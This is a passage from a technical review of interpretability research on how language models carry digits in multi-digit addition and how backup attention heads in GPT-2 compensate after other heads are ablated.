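The model also shows why strengthening a few heads can have such a large effect. If we multiply the exact pathway by k, the answer flips where k(6 − d) = 2.5, so the switch point is

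d* = 6 − 2.5/k

This is 3.5 with k = 1 and 4.75 with k = 2, so every prompt at d = 4 would go from wrong to right. This matches the pattern in GPT-2 XL, although the numbers are invented and real heads also affect later layers.

In the terms used for the other networks, this is a blend, though it looks like a hand-off from the outside. The heuristic counts as a fallback for the same reason the lexical mechanism does in list recall.

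### Telling it apart from a real gate

A real *gate* would be a part of the network that lets one pathway through on easy instances and another on hard ones. Suppose that only the exact pathway contributes up to d = 3, and only the heuristic from d = 4. The network gives the same answers as before, but interventions have different effects. The table shows the right token's lead over the wrong one:

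| | Both run, d = 3 | Both run, d = 4 | Gate, d = 3 | Gate, d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −2.5 |
| Heuristic ablated | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Exact pathway doubled | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6 | −2.5 |

The easiest measurement is each pathway's contribution to the logits at every difficulty, which requires no intervention. If both pathways always run, the heuristic's contribution stays flat and the exact pathway's declines smoothly. If a gate switches between them, both contributions jump at the switch point.

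Ablating the heuristic is more informative, especially on easy instances. At d = 3, the correct answer's logit lead grows by 2.5 if both pathways run, but doesn't change if there is a gate. The answer is right in both cases, so the test has to measure logits rather than accuracy. On hard instances, ablating the heuristic restores the right answer only if the exact pathway is still running. But other heads may compensate for an ablation, which would make both results harder to interpret.

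A gate also needs a signal that the instance is hard. Patching that signal from a hard instance into an easy one should change which pathway contributes, even though the exact pathway could still have computed the answer. If both pathways run all the time, there is no signal to patch. A smooth decline in the exact pathway doesn't rule out a gate, because another component could be gradually suppressing that pathway.

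The bracket results better fit the version without a gate. Multiplying the reliable heads' output by at most 2 restored the right answer, which would be impossible if a gate had reduced that output to zero. A gate that only weakened the heads could still produce the same result. To rule that out, researchers would need to follow the reliable heads' contributions from one bracket to four and trace what makes them shrink. Ablating the unreliable components at each depth would test whether they cause the errors.

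## Longer sums: limited carrying and changing circuits

For two-digit sums, language models can combine an approximate pathway with an exact one and largely avoid carrying. Carrying is harder to avoid on longer sums. Many models use a separate token for each digit, so they write the answer one digit at a time from the left, but carries start on the right. To write the first digit of 147 + 255 = 402, a model has to account for the carry from 7 + 5, which raises the tens column from 9 to 10 and produces a second carry.

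Accuracy falls as sums get harder, and researchers disagree about why. Some argue that models keep using one procedure, which can't track carries across enough digits. Others report that the circuit changes with the length of the numbers. Most of the evidence comes from small language models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, that answer without writing out any steps.

### Looking one column ahead

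Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models decide whether to add a carry by looking only at the next column to the right. Let t be the sum of the two digits in that column. The column may itself receive a carry of 0 or 1, so the carry it passes on is one of two values:

⌊t/10⌋ or ⌊(t + 1)/10⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. If the two values agree, the model uses that value. If they differ, it picks one at random.

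For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13. Both 1.3 and 1.4 round down to 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which is correct. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, and 0.9 and 1.0 round down to 0 and 1. The model then writes 3 or 4 with equal probability, and only 4 is correct. When adding two numbers, 9 is the only column sum that causes this problem.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model using this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Two digits can have 19 sums, from 0 to 18. The rule always works for 18 of them but only half the time when the sum is 9, so they divide 18.5 by 19. But the sums are not equally likely. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9 and only one adds up to 18. With random digits, the model therefore has to guess one time in ten, and its accuracy should be 95%.

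With no worked example in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B got the first digit right 92.2% of the time, Mistral-7B 94.0% and Gemma-2-9B 98.8%. With one worked example, the figures were 94.6%, 96.2% and 99.2%. Baeumel and colleagues treat the rule as an upper limit on performance, but Gemma-2-9B made only about a quarter of the errors the rule predicts, even without an example.

### Five kinds of sum

A better test is whether the errors occur on the right sums. Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 three-digit sums, which differ in where carries occur. The table gives the percentage of first digits that each model got right:

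| Kind of sum | Example | Rule predicts | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 99 |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 50 | 68 | 77 | 94 |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 50 | 75 | 71 | 80 |

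The models did worst on the two sets where the rule can only give a guess, which is good evidence that a column sum of 9 causes the difficulty. But they averaged 71.5%, 74% and 87% over these two sets, which is better than guessing. Without any information about the units, a model could not average more than 50%, because a habit of carrying would lower its accuracy on one set by as much as it raised it on the other. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B tends to carry when unsure. That would explain its 94% on sums where carrying is right, but not its 80% on sums where carrying is wrong.

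Their probe results are compatible with the models using a weak signal from the units. When Mistral and the Gemma models produce the first digit, the probes recovered that digit accurately and the tens digit less well. They never recovered the units digit more than 24% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models don't use the units. However, guessing would be right about 10% of the time, and a model can represent whether the units produce a carry without representing the exact units digit.

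The causal evidence comes from Gemma-2-9B. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) had identified groups of MLP neurons associated with particular digits of the answer. Baeumel and colleagues recorded the activity of the tens-digit neurons in layers 28 to 31 on sums where the tens produce a carry, such as 347 + 482, and patched it into sums where they don't, such as 347 + 231. Over 200 samples, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8.

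These neurons clearly help pass on a carry from the tens. But the experiment does not test whether they miss carries that start further right, which is the limitation the rule describes. Patching in activity from 347 + 255, where the carry starts in the units, would test this.

### When one token holds three digits

Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit answer as a single token, so it has to compute all three digits together. It got the first digit right on 99% of the "no carry" sums and on every sum in the other four sets. It can therefore follow a carry through a column whose digits add up to 9, as long as the carry stays within a token.

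Baeumel and colleagues used six-digit sums, whose answers take two tokens, to see whether the limit reappears between tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634, a carry starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds into the thousands, which belong to the first token. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on such sums. Llama-3-70B got that digit right 79% of the time without carries, 67% with a carry directly from the hundreds, and 48% with a carry from further right. The second drop fits the rule, but the rule doesn't explain the first, because a direct carry comes from only one column away.

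### Adding more than two numbers

Baeumel and colleagues also tested sums of up to 11 three-digit numbers. With more numbers, carries can be larger, so more column sums are ambiguous. Four numbers can produce a carry of up to 3, which makes any column sum ending in 7, 8 or 9 ambiguous. For example, the tens digits in 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 add up to 28. The carry to the hundreds could be 2 or 3, and it is 3 because the units carry 2.

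The predicted accuracy on the first digit is 87.8% for four numbers, 66.4% for eight and 55.5% for ten. Mistral and the Gemma models stayed close to these predictions but fell somewhat below them on sums of about eight or more numbers. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models saw few sums this long in training.

These predictions again treat all column sums as equally likely. With random digits, a column sum is equally likely to end in any digit, so for k numbers, up to ten, the rule has to guess with probability (k − 1)/10. Since half the guesses are right, the expected accuracy is

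1 − (k − 1)/20

This gives 95% for two numbers, 85% for four, 65% for eight and 55% for ten. The correction is small, so the overall match with the models still holds.

The random choice matters, though, because the possible carries aren't equally likely. When the digits in a column of four numbers sum to 29, any incoming carry makes the outgoing carry 3, and four random digits produce a carry about 93% of the time. When they sum to 27, the outgoing carry is 3 only if the incoming carry is also 3, which happens about 2% of the time. A model that always chose the likelier carry could look just one column ahead and still get about 95% of first digits right, so the short lookahead alone doesn't explain why the models did so much worse.

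### A noisy estimate instead of a coin toss

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that models estimate the carry from all the columns to the right, but imprecisely. They studied Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers. In their account, the model tracks a continuous quantity called the *carry potential*:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 293, Φ = 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40, which is safely between 1 and 2. For 147 + 255, Φ = 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so a small error could push the estimate below 1 and lose the carry.

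Qwen3-4B's errors did cluster where Φ was close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues modelled the error in the estimate of Φ as random noise with standard deviation σ, with a best fit of σ ≈ 0.05 (R² = 0.80). σ rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five. At σ = 0.25, about 5% of carries would be wrong even when Φ is exactly halfway between two whole numbers.

This formula also fits some of Baeumel and colleagues' results surprisingly well. With σ = 0.05 and random digits, it predicts 68% accuracy on sums where the tens add up to 9 and the units produce a carry, 76% where the tens add up to 9 but the units don't produce a carry, and at least 97% on the other three sets. Gemma-2-2B scored 68%, 75% and 96–99%. The match is probably partly luck, because the noise level comes from a different model and longer numbers. To fit Gemma-2-9B's results, the formula would need less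 noise and a bias towards carrying.

When the tens digits add up to 9, the one-column rule predicts the same accuracy whatever the units are, while the noisy-estimate account predicts the most errors when the units add up to 9 or 10 and fewer when they add up to 0 or 18. Researchers could check this by sorting the models' existing answers to these sums by the total of the units digits.

Wen and colleagues' causal evidence is limited. They shifted the model's final-layer activity along a direction that separates smaller carries from larger ones, which changed the digit it wrote. Answers near a threshold changed after smaller shifts than answers farther from one. But final-layer activity almost directly determines the next token, so the experiment provides little evidence about how earlier layers estimate the carry.

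Judging by their probes, more of the errors seem to come from the carry than from the column sum. When they computed each digit from the column sum and carry that the probes recovered, 86.7% of the digits were right. Substituting the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while substituting the true column sum raised it to 90.5%.

In both accounts, the model uses the same procedure on easy and hard sums, and doesn't switch to another when that procedure becomes unreliable. The difficulty comes from where the carries occur, and longer sums are harder because they have more columns in which the model can make an error.

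### Small networks that carry correctly

Transformers can learn to carry exactly. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) first examined a one-layer network trained only on addition. For a middle digit of the answer, one of its three attention heads handles the digits in that column. Another checks whether the column to its right sums to 9 or produces a carry, and the third checks whether the column after that produces a carry.

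This network can handle 45 + 55, where a carry passes through one column whose digits sum to 9, but it is unreliable on 445 + 555, where the carry passes through two such columns. Quirke and Barez predicted this weakness from their analysis and then confirmed it. The network has a limited lookahead much like the one Baeumel and colleagues propose, but two columns long.

In Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, the networks have two or more layers and use a procedure without this limit. It gives each column one of three labels:

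- 0 if its digits add up to 8 or less, so it can't produce a carry.
- 1 if they add up to 10 or more, so it must produce one.
- U, for uncertain, if they add up to 9.

The network then combines the labels from left to right. A 0 or a 1 determines the carry, and a U, where the one-column rule has to guess, takes the value of the next column to the right. The units column receives no carry, so its label is always 0 or 1. For 147 + 255, the tens column is U and the units column is 1, so the hundreds receive a carry. For 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens are both U, so both take the value 1 from the units.

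Quirke and colleagues trained 46 networks to add, subtract or do both, and 29 of them made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. All 27 accurate networks that could add contained the components that the procedure requires, in an order that would allow it to work. In a five-digit adder, keeping only 48 of 152 components preserved 94% of the accuracy, or 62% under a harsher form of ablation. Keeping 48 randomly chosen components preserved none of the accuracy.

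Quirke and colleagues tested how four networks carry. When they patched in activity that changed only the deciding carry, the answer digit that depended on it changed, but it did not when the patch left that carry unchanged. This is much better evidence for a carrying algorithm than accuracy alone. They did not identify a single head that selects the deciding column, and in the larger networks they could not determine where the carry signal comes from.

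The training data matter because long carries are rare. The longest kind occurs in only about 3 in 10,000 random ten-digit sums, so Quirke and colleagues adjusted 60% of the training data to include more difficult cases. But adding hard examples alone did not reduce the error. The smallest design that reduced it significantly had two layers with three heads each.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports explicit carrying in a small network that multiplies. The answer had a space before each digit, and the network stored the incoming carry at that space. The paper suggests that large pretrained models lack a systematic carry because their training data never required them to learn one. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that large language models use their algorithm.

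### Circuits that vary with the length of the numbers

In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) argue that Gemma-2-2B's method itself changes. They divided addition problems into 64 classes by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight, and looked for a separate circuit for each class.

Their definition starts from a distance ρ between circuits. A model is *algorithmically stable* over a set of classes if, for every two classes s and t,

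ρ(circuit for s, circuit for t) ≤ ε

where ε is a chosen tolerance. An *algorithmic phase transition* occurs between two classes if their circuits differ by at least ε. Any unstable model therefore has a phase transition by definition. The name suggests a sudden change, but circuits that drifted slightly from one class to the next would also qualify once the total difference was large enough.

To find the circuits, Sun and colleagues ran the model on one sum and patched the output of one attention head into its run on another sum of the same class. They measured how much this raised the probability of the first sum's answer. Repeating this for every head gave each class a list of scores, and they compared the lists. They reported three groups:

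- *Symmetric* sums, where both numbers have the same length.
- *Boundary* sums, where one number has a single digit.
- *Interior* sums, which are all the rest.

Influential heads for symmetric sums were mostly in layers 14 to 17. Those for boundary sums were in both early and late layers, and those for interior sums were spread more widely. Sun and colleagues suggest that interior sums use the symmetric and boundary circuits together.

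Sun and colleagues don't identify an algorithm for any of the groups, and say this remains to be done. Their circuits also cover only attention heads. They left out MLPs because they thought MLPs mainly recall facts, but the studies of shorter sums found that MLPs do much of the arithmetic. So two classes could use different heads to find the digits and then add them in the same way.

The groups depend more on the relative length of the numbers than on their size, so 2-digit + 2-digit sums are in the same group as 8-digit + 8-digit sums, while 8-digit + 7-digit sums are in another. When two numbers have different lengths, matching digits are at different distances from each other in the prompt. A change in the heads that line up the digits could produce these groups even if the model adds and carries in the same way.

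Falling accuracy also makes the comparison harder. Sun and colleagues noticed the groups in a table of accuracies before comparing the circuits, so some differences between circuits may simply reflect how often the model fails.

### Circuit stability as a predictor of accuracy

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025), by the same lead author, applies a more detailed measure to the same model and the same 64 classes. It uses *soft circuits*, which include MLPs and keep the importance scores of all the model's roughly 79,000 connections instead of only the highest-ranked ones. Sun then calculates the correlation between two classes' rankings of connections, where 1 means identical rankings. *Circuit stability* is the average correlation between classes.

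Linking every two classes with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five clusters. These contained sums where:

- both numbers have the same length;
- the lengths differ by one digit;
- the first number is longer;
- the second number is longer;
- the second number has a single digit.

The number of clusters depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 classes formed one cluster, which suggests that they share important components. Most of the classes' separation into clusters appeared at thresholds between 0.58 and 0.79. The clusters differ from the three groups in the earlier paper, even though the model and the classes are the same. Relative length matters in both studies, but the exact boundaries seem to depend on the method.

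Sun argues that unstable circuits are associated with poor generalisation. The model got 70% of sums right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one but 47% in the reverse order, although a model that had learned that a + b = b + a should do equally well in both. The circuits for these two classes of sum also fell into different clusters. Accuracy was 67% with two six-digit numbers but 22% when the second number had seven digits.

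However, accuracy can fall just as far within a cluster. For numbers of equal length, it changed as follows:

| Digits in each number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 94% | 88% | 85% | 75% | 67% | 48% | 22% |

If every column were an independent step with a 95% chance of success, the model would get about 66% of the eight-digit sums right. Its accuracy actually falls much more steeply, yet all these sums belong to one cluster. A stable circuit therefore does not ensure accuracy on long sums. Sun points out that accuracy declines smoothly within the cluster, which would fit a single procedure that gets less reliable with length.

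Sun's other main test used phi-1.5, a small language model, on logical expressions made from "True", "False", "not", "and" and "or". If an expression contains only "not", adding brackets never changes its value, so a model should be able to use the same circuit with and without them. But phi-1.5's circuits differed significantly, and adding brackets lowered accuracy by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the value. The circuits differed here too, but accuracy stayed much more stable. The same was true after adding "or".

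Sun concludes that stability is desirable only where the task calls for the same treatment. That is reasonable, but it makes stability less useful as a predictor. Different circuits accompanied failure in one test and success in the other two, so the measurement is hard to interpret without knowing how the task should work.

A third test compared direct answers with written reasoning on questions about sport. In both models that Sun tested, written reasoning raised accuracy and made the circuits from five random parts of the dataset more similar. The parts did not differ in difficulty, so this gives little evidence about how a model changes between easy and hard questions.

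These results all concern groups of questions. As *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) notes, Sun does not predict which individual sums a model will get wrong. The accounts based on carrying do make such predictions. Sun also accepts that two different circuits may perform the same procedure, so neither study establishes that Gemma-2-2B switches to another way of adding.

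For a more direct comparison, researchers could combine the two lines of work by keeping the lengths of both numbers fixed, varying only how far carries travel, and comparing circuits on correct answers. If the circuits stayed the same while errors increased, that would favour a limited carrying procedure. Varying the lengths while avoiding carries would show how much of the change in circuits comes from lining up the digits.

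### Larger models and sums of up to 100 digits

Large models also make errors on long sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested several large models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for 100 sums of two numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits and told the models to write only the answer. Without tools, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer.

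Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of Claude's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini's. One is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted sideways. The other is a *close carry* error, where the model carries from a column that totals 9 or fails to carry from one that totals 10. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini mostly misaligned the numbers.

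Digit misalignment seems to depend partly on how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, which leaves one or two at the end if the length is not a multiple of three. It was more accurate when no digits were left over. Length can therefore affect accuracy for reasons unrelated to carrying.

Bie and colleagues studied close carries using sums with exactly 15 of them, which typically had about 75 digits. The position of the first carry error was often close to what would be expected if every carry had the same independent chance of error, especially in Gemma 3 27B. However, several models did better than expected on the last close carry.

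This pattern gives no reason to suspect that the models change how they carry partway through a long sum. It doesn't distinguish the one-column rule from a noisy estimate, because a column's total includes any incoming carry. A total of 10 could come from digits that add up to 9, plus a carry, where the one-column rule can only produce a guess, or from digits that add up to 10 by themselves, where the rule always carries. Failures when the digits alone add up to 10 would be evidence against the rule, but Bie and colleagues do not report the two cases separately.

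Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually calculated the sum with a short Python script. Its remaining errors occurred when it did not run code or copied the result incorrectly.

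## Backup attention heads: replacements after damage and on harder sentences

Backup heads are attention heads that contribute more after other heads are ablated. Researchers discovered them in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, while studying how the model does *indirect object identification*. For example, the right continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary".

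So far, nearly all the evidence that backup heads take over comes from damaged models. These heads would be a natural fallback if they also took over on sentences that the usual heads handle badly, but in the closest study of harder sentences, the model still used its usual heads.

### How GPT-2 picks the name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposes that GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name had a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

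Their circuit contains 26 attention heads of seven types. It works in three steps:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and record its position. *Induction heads* get the same information with the help of *previous token heads*, which copy information about the first "John" to the word after it.
2. At the final "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) collect this information from the second "John" and pass it to the name movers, which then attend less to "John".
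3. The *name movers* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. Two *negative name movers*, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads reduce the model's loss when it is wrong by making it less confident.

To test the second step, they replaced only the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers with activity from a sentence containing three unrelated names. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". With everything outside the circuit ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the average logit difference, but this average does not show how well the circuit fits individual sentences or the worst cases.

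Then Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now had large direct effects on the output, and they called the eight strongest of these heads *backup name movers*. In the undamaged model, only four of the eight closely resembled name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

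### What makes up for the missing heads

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much each group of heads directly adds to the logit difference before and after the name movers are gone:

| | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

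The model's logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backup heads were already contributing before the damage and almost tripled their contribution after it, but this accounted for only about half of the compensation. The rest came from the other heads, whose combined effect changed from opposing the right name to slightly favouring it.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, identified a mechanism that helps explain this. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of whatever word the model is already about to predict. Suppose the name movers add 2.5 to the logit of "Mary" and head 10.7 then subtracts 1. Without the name movers, head 10.7 has little to suppress, so the logit loses 2.5 but regains up to 1, even though no other head has started to copy names. Consistent with this, Gong and colleagues repeatedly found head 10.7 among the eight heads whose direct contribution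 increased most.

Compensation also occurs in other models and tasks. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts, such as which sport a player is known for. In its examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more, while most others hardly changed. The paper named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation.

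Wang and colleagues suspected that backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for such compensation, or *self-repair*, in ordinary text. They ablated single heads in several families of models and compared how much each head directly added to the right word's logit with how much the logit fell. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

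Part of this self-repair needs no reaction from any other component. Before the model turns the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number S that reflects its size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If ablation changes the head's direct contribution by Δd, the right word's logit changes by

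(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δd

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, a drop of less than half the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution, but treat the figure as a rough guide.

However, normalisation does not explain the backups in the name task. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed, the backups still gained about 80% as much importance as usual.

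Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head adds. If a head adds x and a neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the model loses only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron often made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution. Different neurons did this on different texts. In Pythia-160M, no last-layer neuron was among the ten most helpful in more than 16% of the cases examined.

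### A gradual response, present before the damage

Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in steps of 25%. The size of the backups' output grew by about 4% of its original value at each step, with no sign of a threshold. If the backups responded only to a failure, their output should have stayed flat until the name movers had weakened past some point.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is a fixed relation between components, already at work in the undamaged model. They took pairs of sentences that differed only in which name was which, and adjusted the activity of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 between its values on the two sentences. The strength of the signal, λ, is 1 when the activity is normal, 0 when it favours neither name and −1 when it fully favours the wrong one. They then measured how much each later head helped the right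 answer, and found that this roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = a + γλ

Here a and γ are constants for each head. A negative γ means the head helps more, or does less harm, as the name movers' signal weakens. Ten heads in the circuit come late enough to respond, and seven fitted such a line, all with a negative γ.

γ was −0.89 for head 10.7 but only −0.13 for head 11.2, the most responsive backup. This means that when λ falls from 1 to 0, their contributions rise by 0.89 and 0.13. The γ values for all seven heads that the study lists as backups add up to only −0.32. These effects can overlap because some heads act through others, but most of the compensation in this test seems to come from weaker suppression rather than from the backups.

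The results of Ahmad and colleagues, like those of Gong and colleagues, count against a sudden switch, but Ahmad and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out a slightly curved response.

Researchers disagree more about how much self-repair this explanation covers. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is too noisy to be likely to have a single clear mechanism, whereas Ahmad and colleagues believe they have found one. Some of the noise may come from ablation itself. Replacing head 9.6's activity with its average corresponds to a different λ for each pair of sentences, and for 40% of pairs this λ fell outside the range from −1 to 1. However, the evidence for the straight-line relation comes from the name task and one true-or-false task, where 68 of the 81 components tested in four larger models had a clear slope. That isn't enough to account for all self-repair in ordinary text, especially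 since normalisation also contributes there.

Values of λ between −1 and 1 correspond to activity that occurs in undamaged models, so the relation also gives a prediction for difficult sentences. When the name movers' signal is weaker, head 10.7 should suppress the answer less and the backups should contribute slightly more, but not nearly enough to call it a takeover.

### Sentences that repeat both names

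Discarding repeated names should fail when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the errors came from repeating the right name rather than from the extra text.

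Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences that contain the right name once, twice or three times, always with two occurrences of the wrong name. If the model discarded the most frequent name, it should get the last group wrong. But it still favoured the right name on average, though less clearly. The table shows the average logit difference for the full model, for the original circuit with everything else ablated, and for a circuit with some connections restored:

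| Occurrences of the right name | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with restored connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the harder sentences, the original circuit did better than the full model. This is a side effect of the ablation, not evidence that the circuit generalises well. The circuit's repetition-detecting heads receive input only from the second "John", because other connections hardly mattered on ordinary sentences. The harder sentences are hard because "Mary" is repeated too, but ablating those connections removes that information, so the circuit suppresses "John" every time.

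Nainani and colleagues call this *S2 hacking*, where S2 is the second occurrence of the subject. It appears in S-inhibition head 8.6, which attends about equally to the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. When they restored ten connections to the repetition-detecting heads for each additional "Mary", the circuit's scores fell closer to the full model's.

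The full model seems to get the harder sentences right because it does not treat the two names equally. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mainly to the second "John". The model also does better when the right name comes first. Nainani and colleagues traced this partly to head 2.2, an early head that tends to favour whichever name comes first, but they did not fully explain how the model chooses.

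They also searched again for heads that directly affect the output. They found the same name movers, and no other head had a large enough effect to count as a new one. This search would probably have found a backup that had taken over. Their finding that the harder sentences reuse all 26 heads is less informative, because the 26 already include the eight backups. They don't report the backups' contributions separately, so a small increase like the one Ahmad and colleagues' results predict could have gone unnoticed.

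These results look more like one procedure receiving conflicting information than a switch to a different one. The model detects both repetitions and suppresses both names to some extent, which reduces the correct name's lead.

### Why a backup may not help on a hard sentence

Ablating the name movers disrupts the copying step but leaves the earlier steps intact. Those steps still compute which name to avoid, so any other head that can copy names can use this information. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the activity that the name movers normally receive, the backups started to copy names. Both kinds of head therefore seem to respond to the same signal.

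When a sentence repeats both names, this shared signal is ambiguous, and replacing one copying head with another would not fix that. We may therefore learn little about this kind of difficulty from the ablation experiments. A better test would disrupt only the copying, perhaps by placing a name so far back in a long text that the name movers fail to attend to it.

Rushing and Nanda also report that the backups sometimes move names in undamaged models on more varied text, so the word "backup" describes only what these heads do in one narrow set of sentences. But Rushing and Nanda don't connect this activity with difficult sentences or with weak name movers. Different heads could simply handle different kinds of text.

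### More concentrated circuits in some models

In GPT-2, each attention head has its own keys and values, which determine where it can attend and what it can copy. Many newer models use *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads share keys and values. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. In the name task, removing 80% of the logit difference took two to five ablations in the Pythia models, but only one in each Qwen2.5 model.

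This might suggest that models with grouped-query attention have fewer backups, but the comparison is not quite even. Ablating shared values affects every head in the group, so one ablation can do more damage in Qwen2.5. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head is also in the first layer, so damage can spread to all later layers. Any backups for copying names would probably be in those layers and receive the damaged input. Venkatesh ablated random middle-layer heads for comparison and found no damage, but this doesn't show how much damage ablating a random first-layer head would do. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data and methods.

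Gong and colleagues found signs of compensation in both designs. They studied how eight other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, continue repeated sequences. In all eight, adding the heads that gained importance after an ablation made the circuit more complete than adding random heads did.

Venkatesh compared easier and harder inputs only for factual recall. The easier set contained facts that every model in a family knew, and the harder set contained all the facts that a particular model knew, including the easier ones. The most important heads were the same for both sets in Qwen2.5 but changed in Pythia-6.9B, where removing 80% of the model's accuracy took 93 ablations on the easier set and only four on the harder one. The model may have less redundancy for harder facts, but Venkatesh didn't test whether any head replaced another.

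### What would show a natural hand-off

To show that a backup takes over on hard inputs, researchers would need to sort sentences by difficulty in advance and study them in an undamaged model. Together, these results would make a strong case:

- As sentences get harder, the name movers' direct contribution falls and the backups' contribution rises. A growing share for the backups is not enough, because their share would grow even if only the name movers changed.
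- Fixing the backups' output at its average for easy sentences has little effect on easy sentences but causes wrong answers on hard ones.
- Ablating the name movers on hard sentences changes little, even when the backups' output is held at its value from the undamaged run. Without this precaution, the ablation could itself cause the compensation.
- The backups' increase remains when the normalisation is held fixed.

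None of these studies has shown such a hand-off. Gradually weakening the name movers resembles a gradual failure, but the experimenter causes it and the sentences stay equally easy. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) corrupts the input and disables random groups of heads, one layer at a time, to test whether recovery depends on particular heads. This comes closer to testing for a hand-off, but disabling random groups is a poor way to identify one between two known sets of heads.

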